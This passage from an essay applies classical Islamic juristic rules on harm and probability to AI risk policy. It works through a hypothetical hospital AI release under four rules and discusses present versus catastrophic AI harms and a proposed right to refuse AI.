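The expected value of a harm is its size multiplied by its probability. Jurists who use the classical ladder instead consider a harm's size only after deciding that it is likely enough to count. A jurist who lowers the standard of proof for graver harms moves towards multiplying size by probability. If he lowers it in exact proportion to the harm's gravity, he is in effect using expected value.

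There are good reasons not to judge remote risks by expected deaths. If eight billion lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A jurist who relied on that figure could forbid almost any activity once someone described a remotely possible way it could lead to extinction. This would also favor people who exaggerated a danger over people who accurately reported a smaller one.

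A jurist can take gravity into account without going so far. He could accept weaker evidence for an irreversible harm that would kill many people, but ignore any danger that has no concrete signs or falls below a fixed minimum probability. Al-Ghazali did something similar on a small scale when he accepted slightly less than certainty for a grave danger to everyone, though the minimum probability would be new. Al-Burhani gives no reason to prefer 1% to 20%, so a jurist who chose a figure would be making a policy decision and should say so.

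### One case under four rules

Suppose hospitals in one country use an AI system whose mistakes kill 1,000 patients a year, and doctors working without it would do no better. A developer offers a far more capable system that would make none of these mistakes. Experts agree that releasing it now carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would kill one million people. If the government delays the release for a year, engineers can remove the danger, but another 1,000 patients will certainly die.

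| Rule | Ruling at 5% | What would change it | Jurists' own view or extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cases do not count | Release | A chance above 50% | The rule is classical; applying it to mass death from AI is an extension |
| Malik's rule on frequent harm | Release one system, but block a long series | The number of releases | Malik ruled on credit sales; counting future AI releases is an extension |
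| Gravity lowers the standard of proof, with a minimum of 1% | Delay | A minimum above 5% | Al-Burhani mentions gravity; the figures are an extension |
| People must repel possible harm | Investigate, with no preference between release and delay | Evidence that one choice is harmless | Theologians applied the duty to religious belief; applying it to AI is an extension |

Under the rule about rare cases, the 5% chance is a slight supposition, so the jurist counts only the patients' deaths. The rule's weakness is that the jurist would give the same answer at 49%, when the expected toll is 490,000, and the opposite at 51%.

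Malik's rule leads to a different result because he judged the practice as a whole rather than each sale. One release with a 5% risk is hardly a frequent harm. But if developers release *n* such systems, each with an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at the fourteenth release. A Maliki could therefore block the practice while accepting that any single release would probably be safe.

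If the seriousness of a harm lowers the standard of proof, the size of the catastrophe matters from the start. The expected toll of releasing the system is 50,000 deaths, compared with 1,000 for delay. A jurist who relied on expected value alone would require the delay whenever the chance of catastrophe was above 0.1%. A jurist who set a minimum probability of 1% would still require the delay in this case, but one who set it at 10% would permit the release.

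The duty to repel possible harm applies to both choices, because delay is certain to cause patients' deaths. The duty therefore supports only an investigation. A month of testing would cause about 83 deaths but might show whether the danger was real.

On these figures, delay seems the best choice, because it removes a large danger and causes a small, known harm. The example favors delay by assuming that the experts agree and the engineers are sure to succeed. If a year's work had only a one-in-100 chance of removing the danger, the delay would save 500 lives on average but lead to 1,000 deaths. Even a jurist who relied on expected value would then allow the release.

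### Whether future harm crowds out present harm

A common objection is that attention to a future catastrophe takes money and sympathy away from people whom AI harms now. In juristic terms, a judge can already hear the complaint of a woman misidentified by a camera, while nobody can say who the victims of a catastrophe would be. Noordin and Zailan add that inequality and unemployment are arguably more urgent in the Muslim world than elsewhere, so diverting resources from them could be especially harmful there.

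Some measures would help both groups, however. Outside inspectors with access to AI systems could find out why a camera misidentifies women in hijab and also look for dangerous abilities in a new model. The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which happens all at once, from an accumulative one, which smaller harms cause over time. A government worried about gradual collapse would have another reason to act against fraud and surveillance now.

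AbuTaleb and colleagues give another reason not to wait. In their account, Muslim scholars responded to social media only after people had formed habits around it, when the scholars could do little more than limit the damage. This supports paying attention to future AI early, though social media's harms were easier to foresee than a machine escaping control.

Other measures help only one group. Correcting a camera's errors does not keep a frontier model under control, while halting the training of new models leaves the faulty camera in use. If a government has only one team of inspectors, the people already suffering have the stronger claim to it under the classical rules. A jurist who accepted weaker proof for graver harms could send the team to the frontier model instead, but only after finding concrete signs of danger.

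### Chaudhary's case for the option to refuse

The National calls for an AI fatwa council of scholars, technologists and ethicists, partly to speed up innovation. Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, is instead concerned that nobody has asked Muslims whether they want AI at all. Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at a Cambridge centre for the study of AI, thinks debates about a good future with AI treat its arrival as settled and leave people to negotiate the terms of their surrender.

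He is suspicious of both hopeful and fearful claims about superintelligence because they add to the power of the companies that make them. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look alive. The illusion of a thinking machine hides the computers and human workers that keep it going. He also compares language models to the golden calf, which the Israelites made by melting down their valuables. Companies, he argues, are melting down humanity's art and writing to make models that some people then venerate.

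Chaudhary concludes that individuals and communities should keep the option to refuse AI in products, services and institutions without being disadvantaged. He presents this as an Islamic view of a good future, not a legal ruling, and does not use the harm maxims or estimate probabilities.

Williams's description of AI as hollow gives little reassurance about safety. He reports that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and a system capable of that could be dangerous whether or not it understands anything. But the case for refusal does not depend on that description, because a person may want to deal with a human bank clerk or doctor even if the machine is excellent.

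One person's refusal to use AI cannot protect anyone from a catastrophe caused by someone else's system. An agreement among enough countries to keep AI out of weapons or power grids could do more. Sparing people every disadvantage of refusing would also be expensive, since a bank would have to keep staff for customers who avoided its software.

A jurist could still support the option as a precaution. Ibn Ashur's test for blocking a means depends partly on whether people have an alternative. If hospitals dismiss the doctors who can work without AI, that alternative disappears, and a later government may be unable to switch off a dangerous system without letting patients die. The developer could then plead necessity, even though the hospitals' earlier choices had created it. This argument extends Ibn Ashur's test beyond anything he discussed, but it requires only evidence that people are losing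 the ability to manage without AI, not a forecast of catastrophe.
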